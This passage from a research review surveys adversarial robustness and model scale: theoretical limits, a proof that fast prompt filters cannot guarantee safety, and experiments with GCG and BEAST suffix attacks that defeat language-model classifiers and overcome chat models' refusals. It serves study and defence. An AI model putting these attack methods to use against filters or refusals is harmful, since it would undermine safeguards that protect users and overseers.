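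The law does not apply if developers avoid memorising the noise by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. And if the labels are clean and a simple rule explains them, a small model may fit them smoothly.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs. They estimated that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called the exercise highly speculative. The networks that researchers were then training for robustness had 100 million to 1 billion. The estimate depends on a guess about the effective dimension of photographs, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary and is much smaller than the number of pixels. A company would have to make a similar guess about contracts to get a parameter count from the law.

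### A smooth fit is not enough

Size is necessary here but not sufficient, because a model with a billion parameters can have either a small Lipschitz constant or a very large one. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of network remains non-robust however large it becomes, while another reaches the law's limit at around nd parameters.

A smooth function that fits every training example can still be useless on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke describe one with n(d + 1) parameters, which shows that the law is close to the best possible. The function stores the d features and the label of every training example. Its score equals the label at each stored example, falls smoothly to zero as the distance grows to 1, and stays at zero beyond that. On data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a new input is almost certainly more than 1 away from every stored example,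 so its score is zero, which favors neither label.

Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between a smooth fit and robust accuracy on new inputs a "fantastic open problem." More, Das and colleagues (2026) made some progress on it for squared error in *Does Order Matter*. If a model has Lipschitz constant L and average squared error E on the training set, an attacker who can move each input by a distance ρ can raise that error to at most (√E + Lρ)². Suppose that unpredictable noise contributes 0.25 to the error on new inputs, and that a model has memorised enough of the noise in the training set to reduce its training error to 0.09. With Lρ = 0.1, its training error under attack is at most 0.16. Its error on new inputs under attack is still at least 0.25, so a smooth model can do well on attacked training examples and worse on new ones.

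The gap in this example comes from memorised noise, so it would exist even without an attacker. More and colleagues also derive a minimum Lipschitz constant without assuming isoperimetry. Over the whole class of smooth functions, it grows as n^(1/d), the same rate that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) found for ordinary error. With a thousand features, n^(1/d) is 1.01 for a million examples and 1.03 for a trillion, so this bound restricts very little in high dimensions. For functions whose error under attack is small, the minimum also depends on how far the attacker can move an input. Neither bound includes the number of parameters. More and colleagues connect smoothness with robust generalisation, but they give no reason to expect a larger model to generalise better under attack.

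### Networks of exponential size

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that, when two classes lie well apart, about nd parameters are enough for a network to classify all n training examples correctly under attack, where d is the input dimension. Classifying new inputs correctly under attack can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d.

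The construction places inputs on a grid. Each of the first d − 1 features takes one of K values, and every grid point gets an arbitrary label. The last feature is slightly above one half for one class and slightly below for the other, so without an attacker, the classifier only has to check that feature. An attacker can set it to exactly one half, leaving the classifier to determine the label from the point's position on the grid. Most label assignments have no pattern to exploit, so the network has to store a large share of the labels. With K = 5 and d = 100, the grid has about 10⁶⁹ points.

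The proven minimum is smaller than the number of grid points but still exponential in the number of features, d. For K = 5 it is on the order of 5^((d−1)/6) parameters, which is about 300 billion for 100 features and a 117-digit number for 1,000 features. Any smaller model has a robust error above a fixed level, regardless of the training data. The result also holds for other model families whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters, and even when the attacker can make only very small changes.

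This result weakens Yang and colleagues' argument from well-separated classes, because the grid points are well separated and a perfect robust rule exists, but no network of practical size can represent it. However, the theorem shows this only for some data sets. It also assumes that no part of the data is much rarer than it would be under a uniform distribution, whereas real data sets usually contain many near-duplicates and few unusual examples. Li and colleagues conjecture that the same limit explains why robust accuracy drops on real test data, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

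If the data vary in only k independent ways, with k much smaller than d, the necessary network size grows exponentially with k instead of d. For handwritten digits, Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 for k, compared with 784 pixels. The labels of real contracts presumably also follow patterns, and a network doesn't have to store labels that it can compute from those patterns.

### A theorem in favour of capacity

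*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives a bound that improves with model size. The paper studies in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from solved examples in its prompt (the text it receives) while its parameters stay fixed. For example, the company might show a model ten labelled contracts and ask it to label an eleventh.

The theorem covers something much simpler. The model has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism by which language models relate the parts of a text, and its tasks are linear regressions on Gaussian data. The adversary can shift the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ. With N examples in the prompt and attention heads of dimension m, the worst expected error is at most

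ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

Quadrupling m halves the second term, so the model can tolerate about twice the shift for the same increase in that term. The third term doesn't shrink as m grows, and once it dominates, adding capacity no longer helps. In experiments on artificial regression tasks, with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m to the power of 0.45, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5.

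This adversary changes the relation between inputs and answers, as if the company had changed what it counts as a renewal clause since the model was trained. The theorem doesn't cover a supplier who rewords one contract. The formula is also only an upper bound on the error, so a lower value doesn't prove that the error itself is lower. The whole case for capacity depends on the factor √(d/m), which the paper attributes to a lemma whose stated bound doesn't contain m. The result is therefore weak support for buying a larger model as a defence against suppliers.

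### Robust rules that are hard to find

A robust classifier can exist even when no feasible amount of computing will find it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task for which a robust classifier exists, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find one with useful accuracy. Statistical-query algorithms learn from averages over the data instead of from individual examples.

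Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) strengthened the result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. The robust classifier for their new task tolerates changes about as large as the inputs, but learning the task is computationally hard if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Degwekar and colleagues (2019) continued this work on tasks where a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. Collecting more examples doesn't solve such a task, because the obstacle is the time it takes to learn from them.

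These results rule out a general proof that an efficient training method will find a robust rule whenever one exists, but they may not apply to photographs or contracts. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) calls the distributions used in such results "unnatural" and points out that human perception seems to be robust to small changes in natural images, so some efficient process for classifying those images robustly must exist. He adds that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 seems to be limited by data rather than computing power, since it already fits the training images. But human perception proves only that a robust rule can run efficiently, not that a program can learn one efficiently from a company's files.

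### Detecting attacks instead of withstanding them

A company that can't get a robust classifier might settle for a detector that flags suspicious contracts for a lawyer. Tramèr proved that building one is not much easier, at least if computing time is unlimited. His detector is a classifier that may reject an input. It succeeds on a contract if it labels the original correctly and, for every allowed alteration, either rejects the result or labels it correctly. Anyone with a detector that succeeds against changes up to some size can build a classifier that withstands changes half as large, with at least the same robust accuracy.

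Suppose the detector is robust to up to ten changed words, and a supplier has changed five. If the detector accepts the altered contract, the new classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise it searches every text within five changes of the altered contract until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses the label for that text. The search must succeed, because the original contract is among those texts and the detector accepts it. The text it finds is at most ten changes from the original, and in that range the detector never accepts a text with the wrong label, so the classifier gives the right answer. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

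The search is infeasible in practice, because a 5,000-word contract with a vocabulary of 20,000 has about 10³⁸ versions with five changed words. But the construction uses no additional training data, so limits on what can be learned from data apply to detectors too. Tramèr notes that these limits include Schmidt and colleagues' bound on sample complexity and Tsipras and colleagues' accuracy trade-off, with the size of the allowed change adjusted by a factor of two. The computational hardness results don't carry over, because an efficient detector would yield only an inefficient classifier, which those results allow.

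Tramèr also proved the converse, that any classifier robust to five changes can be turned into a detector robust to ten. The detector rejects any text within five changes of one that the classifier labels differently. Letting a classifier abstain can therefore do little more than double the number of changes it withstands, unless developers find a way to turn extra computing power into robustness.

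He used the theorem to check the published claims for 14 detectors of attacked images. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector's claims implied a robust accuracy of 75%, when the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of these papers had tested their detectors only on static attacks. For defences that come with a mathematical proof, the results for detection and classification matched well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier provably withstood changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255 on 39% of images, and one detector provably handled changes of up to 8 levels on 37%.

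The theorem treats a false alarm on an ordinary contract as seriously as a missed attack. A company with plenty of lawyers to review rejected contracts may mind false alarms less, so a detector that rejects freely could still be useful to it. The theorem also requires a measure of distance under which two successive changes of size five never move a contract more than ten. The number of changed words is such a measure, but a supplier who can use any wording that still binds the company is not limited to changes below a given size.

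### Filters that run faster than the model

Developers often want a filter in front of a language model to be small and use little computing power. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on such filters. They assume that the filter sees only the prompt, runs much faster than the model, and has no access to the model's parameters, although its developers may query the model while training the filter. The filter must also let harmless prompts through with high probability, and there must be many different harmless prompts. The last assumption, from cryptography, is that there are puzzles nobody can solve in much less than a set amount of computing time.

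Under these assumptions, there is a language model and a method of producing prompts that make it give harmful output, such that no filter of this kind can tell these hostile prompts from harmless ones. A filter that accepts nearly all harmless prompts therefore accepts nearly all hostile ones too. Producing the hostile prompts takes about as much computing as producing harmless ones.

Nobody can therefore build a fast prompt filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model. The theorem requires only that one model exists for which such a guarantee is impossible, so it doesn't establish Ball and colleagues' broader conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. They concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million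 in an attack on Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a good reason to distrust a filter whose only support is that nobody has yet broken it, but it isn't evidence that the model a company actually uses has hostile prompts of this kind.

Checking the model's answers instead of its prompts only partly avoids the problem. In a second theorem, Ball and colleagues show that harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones even to a filter that runs longer than the model. The theorem applies only where harm is hard to judge, since a filter for easily recognised harm is trivial to build. In the contract example, the harmful answer is a report that leaves out the renewal clause. To recognise the omission, the filter has to read the contract, which the supplier also wrote.

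The company could also use a prompt filter as powerful as the model, a case the first theorem doesn't cover. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter could replace the model, and that someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

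## Scaling experiments with image classifiers

The theorems cover idealised data, so they can't show how much robustness improves on real inputs with more data or a larger model. Researchers have measured this most closely on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). In the usual threat model, a white-box attacker may change every number by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Carmon and colleagues found that ordinary training on 550,000 images left robust accuracy at zero, so the scaling experiments on CIFAR-10 use adversarial training.

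### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimize the robust risk. The loss L, previously a count of wrong answers, is now a smooth quantity that grows as the network gives the correct category less probability, so it has a useful gradient. Training alternates between an inner search for a harmful alteration and an outer update of the weights.

The inner search is usually projected gradient descent. It starts from a random alteration within the limit and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 numbers. The gradient's sign indicates whether raising or lowering a number would increase the loss, and the search moves each number 2 levels in that direction. If a number ends up more than 8 levels from its original value, the search moves it back to the limit, a step called projection. After ten rounds, a number could have crossed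 the whole permitted range, from 8 levels below its original value to 8 above.

The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, as ordinary training does with the original. The search starts again for the next batch of images, using the updated weights. Many recent versions also include the loss on the original image, using Zhang and colleagues' method of penalising natural and boundary errors separately.

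This searching takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure it in forward passes, each equal to running the network once on an image. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three passes, one for the answer and two for the gradient of the weights. A search step takes about two, because it needs only the gradient of the image, so ten search steps take 20. One more pass gives the answer on the original image, and the final loss and weight update take about six because they involve both the original and the altered image. The total is 27 passes, nine times as many as an ordinary step. A developer can reduce the total by using fewer search steps, but the network then trains against weaker attacks.

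The search can also miss the worst alteration, so researchers test the finished network with other attacks. They usually use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under it. AutoAttack computes new alterations for every network, so it isn't a static attack. But it follows the same procedure each time, and an attacker who tailors the procedure to a particular defence may do better.

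### What computing power buys

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trace the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% in an influential early paper on adversarial training to 71% in 2023. That rise combines better methods, more data and bigger budgets. To study the budgets, they trained 320 networks with between 36 million and 266 million parameters. They varied the loss, the number of search steps and the length of training, and gave some of the networks a million computer-generated images in addition to the real ones. They then took the best network at each level of computing and fitted a curve:

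robust accuracy (%) = 50.86 × (computing)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computing multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.023. A network at 60% would gain 1.4 points from a tenfold increase and 2.8 points from a hundredfold increase. Debenedetti and colleagues contrast this slow growth with the much higher rates that earlier work found for ordinary accuracy. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to computing.

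The exponent is a rough estimate, because the networks covered only a hundredfold range of computing and the study has no confidence intervals. Debenedetti and colleagues also followed a published recipe with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58% but got 59.92%, even after checking their code and settings. That unexplained difference is larger than the fitted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing. Networks that trained on generated images did noticeably better, which suggests that a shortage of data limited the others.

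### Model size, data and a predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues varied model size and data separately, in 238 training runs. Their networks had from 6 million to 316 million parameters and trained on 5 million to 100 million generated images, with almost no repeats. The images also varied in quality. The measure of quality was FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match, and it ranged from 35.5 for the worst set to 1.65 for the best. The results fitted a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

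loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks only the first term, and more images shrink only the second. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. B and E depend on image quality, and better images lower E.

According to the formula, a developer with good images and a growing computing budget should increase N and D at about the same rate. The leading network of the time, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. This counts against the claim that a larger model is enough, since the computing used for the extra parameters would have improved robustness more if it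 had been used for extra data.

The best network in the experiments trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited size and data. Getting close to that level, about 16 points higher, would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. That is almost a billion times the computation used for the best network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations.

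The formula can be trusted to some extent within the range of the experiments, because it predicted the loss for two sets of images not used to fit it, and networks of the sizes it recommended beat the previous best. The plateau is much less certain, because it lies far above the accuracy of any network in the study and depends on better images than any of the generators produced. The formula also covers only one family of networks, WideResNets, trained with one method.

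Wu, Song and colleagues tested a different kind of network, the vision transformer, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer applies the attention mechanism of language models to patches of an image. Theirs reached 74.97% in 2025, still 15 points below the predicted plateau. They report a gain of 3.9 points over the RobustBench leader in their comparison, but the gain over Bartoldson and colleagues' best network is only about 1.3 points.

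Accuracy also grew slowly in their experiments. The smaller of their two transformers scored 71.31%. The larger one, roughly three times the size, scored 72.17% after the same number of training rounds. Giving the smaller one three times as much training raised its score to 72.52%. Reaching 74.97% required both the larger transformer and five times as much training.

Extra images made a far bigger difference. Wu and colleagues trained the smaller transformer on mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with an attack that takes less compute than AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 56.9% with only the 50,000 real images and 73.8% when nine images in ten were generated. Data can therefore close part of the gap when developers combine it with adversarial training. The company in the contract example would need a supply of realistic contracts to do the same. It would also need a different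 kind of inner search, because words can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixel brightness can.

### Images that people get wrong too

A plateau below 100% might come from a flaw in the formula, or from some attacked images no longer matching their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, sorted the altered images into the ten categories and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. The three people then did the same for the original images.

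The people were about 25% less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. If they had recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, compared with 85.31% for GPT-4.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the alteration had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most participants chose the same wrong category as the network. The rest did not clearly show any object.

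If 727 of the 10,000 images no longer match their labels, a classifier that identifies every image correctly would score about 93% on this benchmark, and one that scores higher is partly guessing or reproducing outdated labels. Leaving out the invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network still misclassifies 1,902 images that the participants could recognise, so invalid images explain only a little over a quarter of its errors.

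The close match between the human average and the predicted plateau is weaker evidence than it looks. Three researchers are a small, unrepresentative sample. The figures also imply that they misjudged more than a tenth of the original images in this set, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The attack also targeted the network rather than the researchers. The share of invalid images may also depend on which network is attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which alterations computed against robust networks misled people more often than those computed against ordinary ones.

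A supplier can produce the equivalent of an invalid image by rewording his renewal clause until it no longer binds the company. The classifier then has no binding clause to find, so counting the rewording as a successful attack makes the classifier look worse than it is.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. The two most robust networks in the table below are about 4 and 6 percentage points below that. The first row, from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), describes a common WideResNet without adversarial training.

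| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet | 94.78% | 0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 79 million parameters | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, best network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, larger transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Among the adversarially trained networks, ordinary and robust accuracy rose together as researchers added data and computing. This fits the view of Raghunathan and colleagues that much of the trade-off between the two comes from a shortage of data. The most robust network is more accurate on ordinary images than the standard WideResNet, but it used far more computing and data, so the comparison doesn't rule out a trade-off. A loss of 4 points can matter a lot in practice. Even a smaller drop, from 99% to 95.8%, would cause a contract classifier that handles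 3,000 contracts a year to make almost 100 more mistakes annually.

A heavier penalty on boundary errors doesn't always increase robustness. When Wu and colleagues doubled the penalty from their preferred value, ordinary accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell from 71.31% to 70.69%. Both kinds of accuracy are lower with more categories. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories, their best transformer had 82.45% ordinary accuracy and 44.07% robust accuracy.

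### Tests that do not search for errors

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, give a more favourable picture of model size. They compared 36 existing image classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, whose developers had trained them on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate on images that each classifier had originally got right, and averaged it over six categories of attack. It fell with the logarithm of model size:

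attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

The formula gives an attack success rate of 34% for a classifier with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. A similar fit for training data gives a drop of only 3.2 points for every tenfold increase. Larger models tend to train on more data, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together. In that fit, ten times as many parameters lowered the rate by 12.5 points, and ten times as much data lowered it by less than half a point. The 36 classifiers also differed in design, training method and data quality, and the fit doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size. The model with the lowest rate, 10.3%, had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models of similar size, trained on about 155 times as many images, did slightly worse.

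All six categories are static attacks in the sense of the contract example, because none involves a search against the classifier. One randomly changes colours, contrast and brightness. Two lay geometric patterns over the image, and another cuts out the object and puts it on a black or noisy background. The last two are public collections. One contains images with blur, noise, simulated weather and similar damage, and the other contains paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of familiar objects. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based attacks still need testing.

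ResNet-50, a common and fairly small classifier, had an average attack success rate of nearly 50% in the study's tests, but Salvatore and colleagues list a standard ResNet-50 with zero robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The study's own results therefore support the claim that larger models cope better with unusual or damaged images, but they can't show whether larger models cope better with an attacker who searches for their mistakes.

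An attacker who can only choose from a fixed list of patterns can still undo much of the apparent benefit of scale. Attacks on one large classifier succeeded 18.5% of the time on average, but a dense pattern of polygons succeeded 62.2% of the time. With the same pattern at the same strength, six people still named more than 93% of the pictures correctly, though they chose among only ten categories and the classifier among a thousand. The same few patterns worked best against nearly every model, and an attacker who could try each pattern once would find them quickly.

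Targeted training improved accuracy on these patterns about as much as using a larger model did. On the ten-category test, the dense pattern reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 to 26%. Zimmerli and colleagues trained another copy for three more rounds, with a simpler polygon pattern on half of the images, and it scored 87% on the dense pattern. A model with more than three times as many parameters and over a hundred times as much training data scored about the same. The retrained networks also did well on patterns with new shapes and rotations, but poorly on patterns with unfamiliar colours. A company that retrains on one supplier's trick could likewise be protected against only some variants of it.

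### Why almost any image is close to a cat

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why networks are so easy to attack. They look at all the inputs to which a network gives a particular category, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then ask in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio:

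dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the formula gives k. For the standard WideResNet's samples, it gives about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the samples that the network classifies as cats look like noise. For real photographs of one category, it gives about 10. A second measure, which uses the distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network's samples.

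A set that extends in nearly every direction leaves few places far away from it. Suppose that every number in an image lies between 0 and 1. Two random images then differ by a squared distance of 1/6 per number on average, or 512 in total. If the "cat" set is flat and extends in d directions, a random image can miss it in the other 3,072 − d directions, and these contribute

(3,072 − d) / 6

to the expected squared distance. That is about 510 when d is 10 and only 2 when d is 3,060. The set doesn't extend forever in its own directions, which adds some distance. In simulations with ellipsoids, the total fell from about 500 for sets of low dimension to about 50 for sets that used all 3,072.

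The simulated distances explain the direction of the effect but not its size. An attacker who can change each number by 8 levels can cover a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, and so could not reach even an ellipsoid at a squared distance of 50. Measurements on real networks are more persuasive. The squared distance from random noise to a network's category was about 600 for the sets of lowest dimension and approached zero for those of highest dimension. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter.

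Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks, from the standard WideResNet to some of the leaders on RobustBench, and found that the dimension falls as robust accuracy rises. Part of this correlation may come from their sampling method. The search starts from random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to attack, the search reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, and the sample is still almost pure noise. Fragile networks would then have a high measured dimension even if dimension does not cause fragility. Training networks to have a lower dimension would directly test whether this makes them more robust, but nobody had trained any of the 18 with that aim.

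More data and larger images don't remove the mismatch by themselves. On ImageNet photographs, a standard ResNet-50 used more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real images. CLIP, which is trained on huge collections of captioned images, used more than 135,000. CLIP's figure was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

Adversarial training reduces the mismatch considerably but doesn't eliminate it. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had a dimension of about 250 by the participation ratio and 150 by the second measure, against 10 and 24 for photographs. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" came closer, with participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some looked like the animals. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and none of its samples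 were recognisable.

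## Scaling experiments with text classifiers

An attacker can't make small brightness changes to a contract's text as they can to a photograph, so the results on photographs may not hold for text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues reported the most extensive public experiments on this question. They turned language models of very different sizes into classifiers, attacked them, trained them on the attacks, and then attacked them again.

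### Ten tokens at the end of a message

Most of the classifiers were built from Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens (words or parts of words). Their shared training data makes the effect of size easier to isolate, although newer models perform better. Howe and colleagues replaced the last layer of each model, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a category. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers did the same with Qwen2.5, a more recent family trained on far more text, using models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They then trained each classifier on 20,000 labelled examples of one task.

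| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy, smallest Pythia | Accuracy, largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Film reviews | Whether a review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpfulness | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmlessness | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |
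| Password | Whether two passwords match | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Word length | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

All three attacks in the study only add a short string to the end of the text. The simplest tries ten random tokens at a time. The strongest, GCG, is a white-box attack that also adds ten tokens. It uses the gradient to find promising replacements, tests 128 of them, keeps the best and repeats. BEAST is a black-box attack that builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. None of the attacks is static, because each searches against the classifier under test.

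This threat model describes the supplier's situation better than a pixel limit does, because adding ten stray words after the signatures would not normally invalidate a renewal clause. But the strings are mostly gibberish, and a lawyer who saw the page would notice them.

The attack success rate in this study covers only the examples that a classifier got right before the attack. Accuracy under attack is therefore

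standard accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A spam classifier with 99% standard accuracy and an attack success rate of 20% gets about 79% of attacked emails right.

### Size without adversarial training

On film reviews, the larger Pythia classifiers were much harder to attack. GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, however, the attack success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million, and size had no visible benefit on word length. For Qwen2.5, size had some benefit on film reviews and harmlessness, none on spam and no clear benefit on helpfulness.

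The figure of 20% for film reviews says little about robust accuracy, because the attack was deliberately short. Howe and colleagues ran GCG for only ten rounds on that task, and for two rounds on some others, since success rates near 0% or 100% would have hidden the differences between models. Longer attacks did better. The researchers fitted the relation between success and computing with a curve of the form

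success rate / (1 − success rate) = c × (attack computing)^a

The left side is the odds of success, and c and a are fitted constants. If a were 0.5, using a hundred times as much compute would multiply the odds by ten, raising a success rate of 1% to about 9%. On a curve like this, the success rate keeps rising toward 100%, so a low rate at one budget doesn't show that a classifier will withstand attacks with a larger budget.

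Larger Pythia classifiers usually took more rounds to defeat, whereas Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took about the same number. Each round takes more computing against a larger model, because the attacker has to run the model to test his changes. This hinders an attacker who runs his own copy, but not a supplier who tests drafts by submitting them to the company, because the company then pays for the computing.

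Size did help consistently on a seventh task, in which Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests. GCG overcame the refusals of larger models less often. But Qwen's developers had given these models safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learned more from it.

### Five rounds of training

Like the version for images, the study's adversarial training alternated between attacking the classifier and updating it, but in larger batches. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 training examples and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered.

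On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. In most of these tests, GCG ran for up to 128 iterations, twice as long as the longest attack used in training, so the classifiers' robustness was not limited to the attack strength they were trained on.

Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or rose, whereas robust image networks lost several points. The narrower threat model may explain the difference. An attacker on CIFAR-10 can change all 3,072 numbers in an image, but here the attacker can only add ten tokens in a known place. A classifier can learn to give those tokens little weight without losing much useful information.

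Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still used more computation in total because each example took more computation to attack and to train on. When a larger classifier started out more robust than smaller ones, the gap generally persisted but did not widen.

Using less computing is probably worth more to the company than using fewer attacked examples. A program generates those examples, and each keeps the label of its original contract, so the lawyer doesn't have to spend any time on them.

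### When the hostile text moves

A company can't know in advance which attack a supplier will use. Howe and colleagues tested whether protection against one attack carries over to another by training classifiers against one and evaluating them against the other. Training against GCG also protected classifiers of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against random tokens gave much less protection against GCG. GCG's success rate against small classifiers fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger classifiers improved even less.

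The researchers then kept GCG but moved the ten tokens. When they inserted the tokens 90% of the way through the text, the larger Pythia classifiers kept most of the protection they had gained from training on attacks at the end. Smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no classifier of any size was reliably protected. The attack at the start took a lot of compute, so the researchers ran it on only one trained copy of each classifier, which makes the size of that failure less certain than the other results.

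A supplier can add text to the cover page as easily as after the signatures. Larger models may be more robust to attacks that differ slightly from those they trained on, but in these experiments the advantage disappeared when the added text moved from one end of the message to the other.

### The offence–defence plot

Attackers and defenders can both buy more computing power, so Howe and colleagues compared what each side gets for it. For each model size, they plotted the computing used for adversarial training on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows how much computing an attacker needs per message to reach a success rate of 2%. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

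attack computing needed = k × (defence computing)^s

where k is a constant for that model size. Doubling the defence computing multiplies the attacker's cost by 2^s. With a slope of 1, the attacker's cost doubles too. With a slope of 0.5, chosen here only as an example, it rises by 41%, and the defender must spend four times as much to double it.

The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study, so the attack success rate rises if both sides double their compute. Howe and colleagues found that the slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

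The plot also gives defenders some reason for optimism. The lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so the attacker needs more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. If that shift continues, attacking a sufficiently large classifier will eventually take more compute than defending it. A developer who keeps increasing both model size and adversarial training could then improve their position against attackers, even though extra training at any one size favours the attacker.

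The experiments establish the slopes for the models tested, but the later advantage for defenders is an extrapolation. Whether it appears also depends on how one measures computing. In absolute terms, a larger model takes more computing to train adversarially and to attack. Howe and colleagues also express both amounts as shares of the computing used to pretrain the model, which largely removes the effect of larger models needing more computing to run. Neither measure includes what the company pays to run a larger classifier on every contract it receives.

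Attacks can require a lot of compute even when the slope is below 1, because the defence figure is a single total for training, whereas the attack figure is for one message. In one comparison on spam, adversarial training used 0.001% as much compute as the model's pretraining. An attacker who used a tenth of that amount on a single email succeeded half the time before the adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. The whole defence took about as much compute as attacking ten emails. This is a serious obstacle for a spammer who must attack each message separately, but much less of one for a supplier with one valuable contract.

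### What a larger classifier costs to train

In the single-author preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used the published data from these experiments to estimate more precisely how the compute needed for defence grows with model size. His analysis covered eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. He registered his method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes, which made it harder to choose an analysis based on its result.

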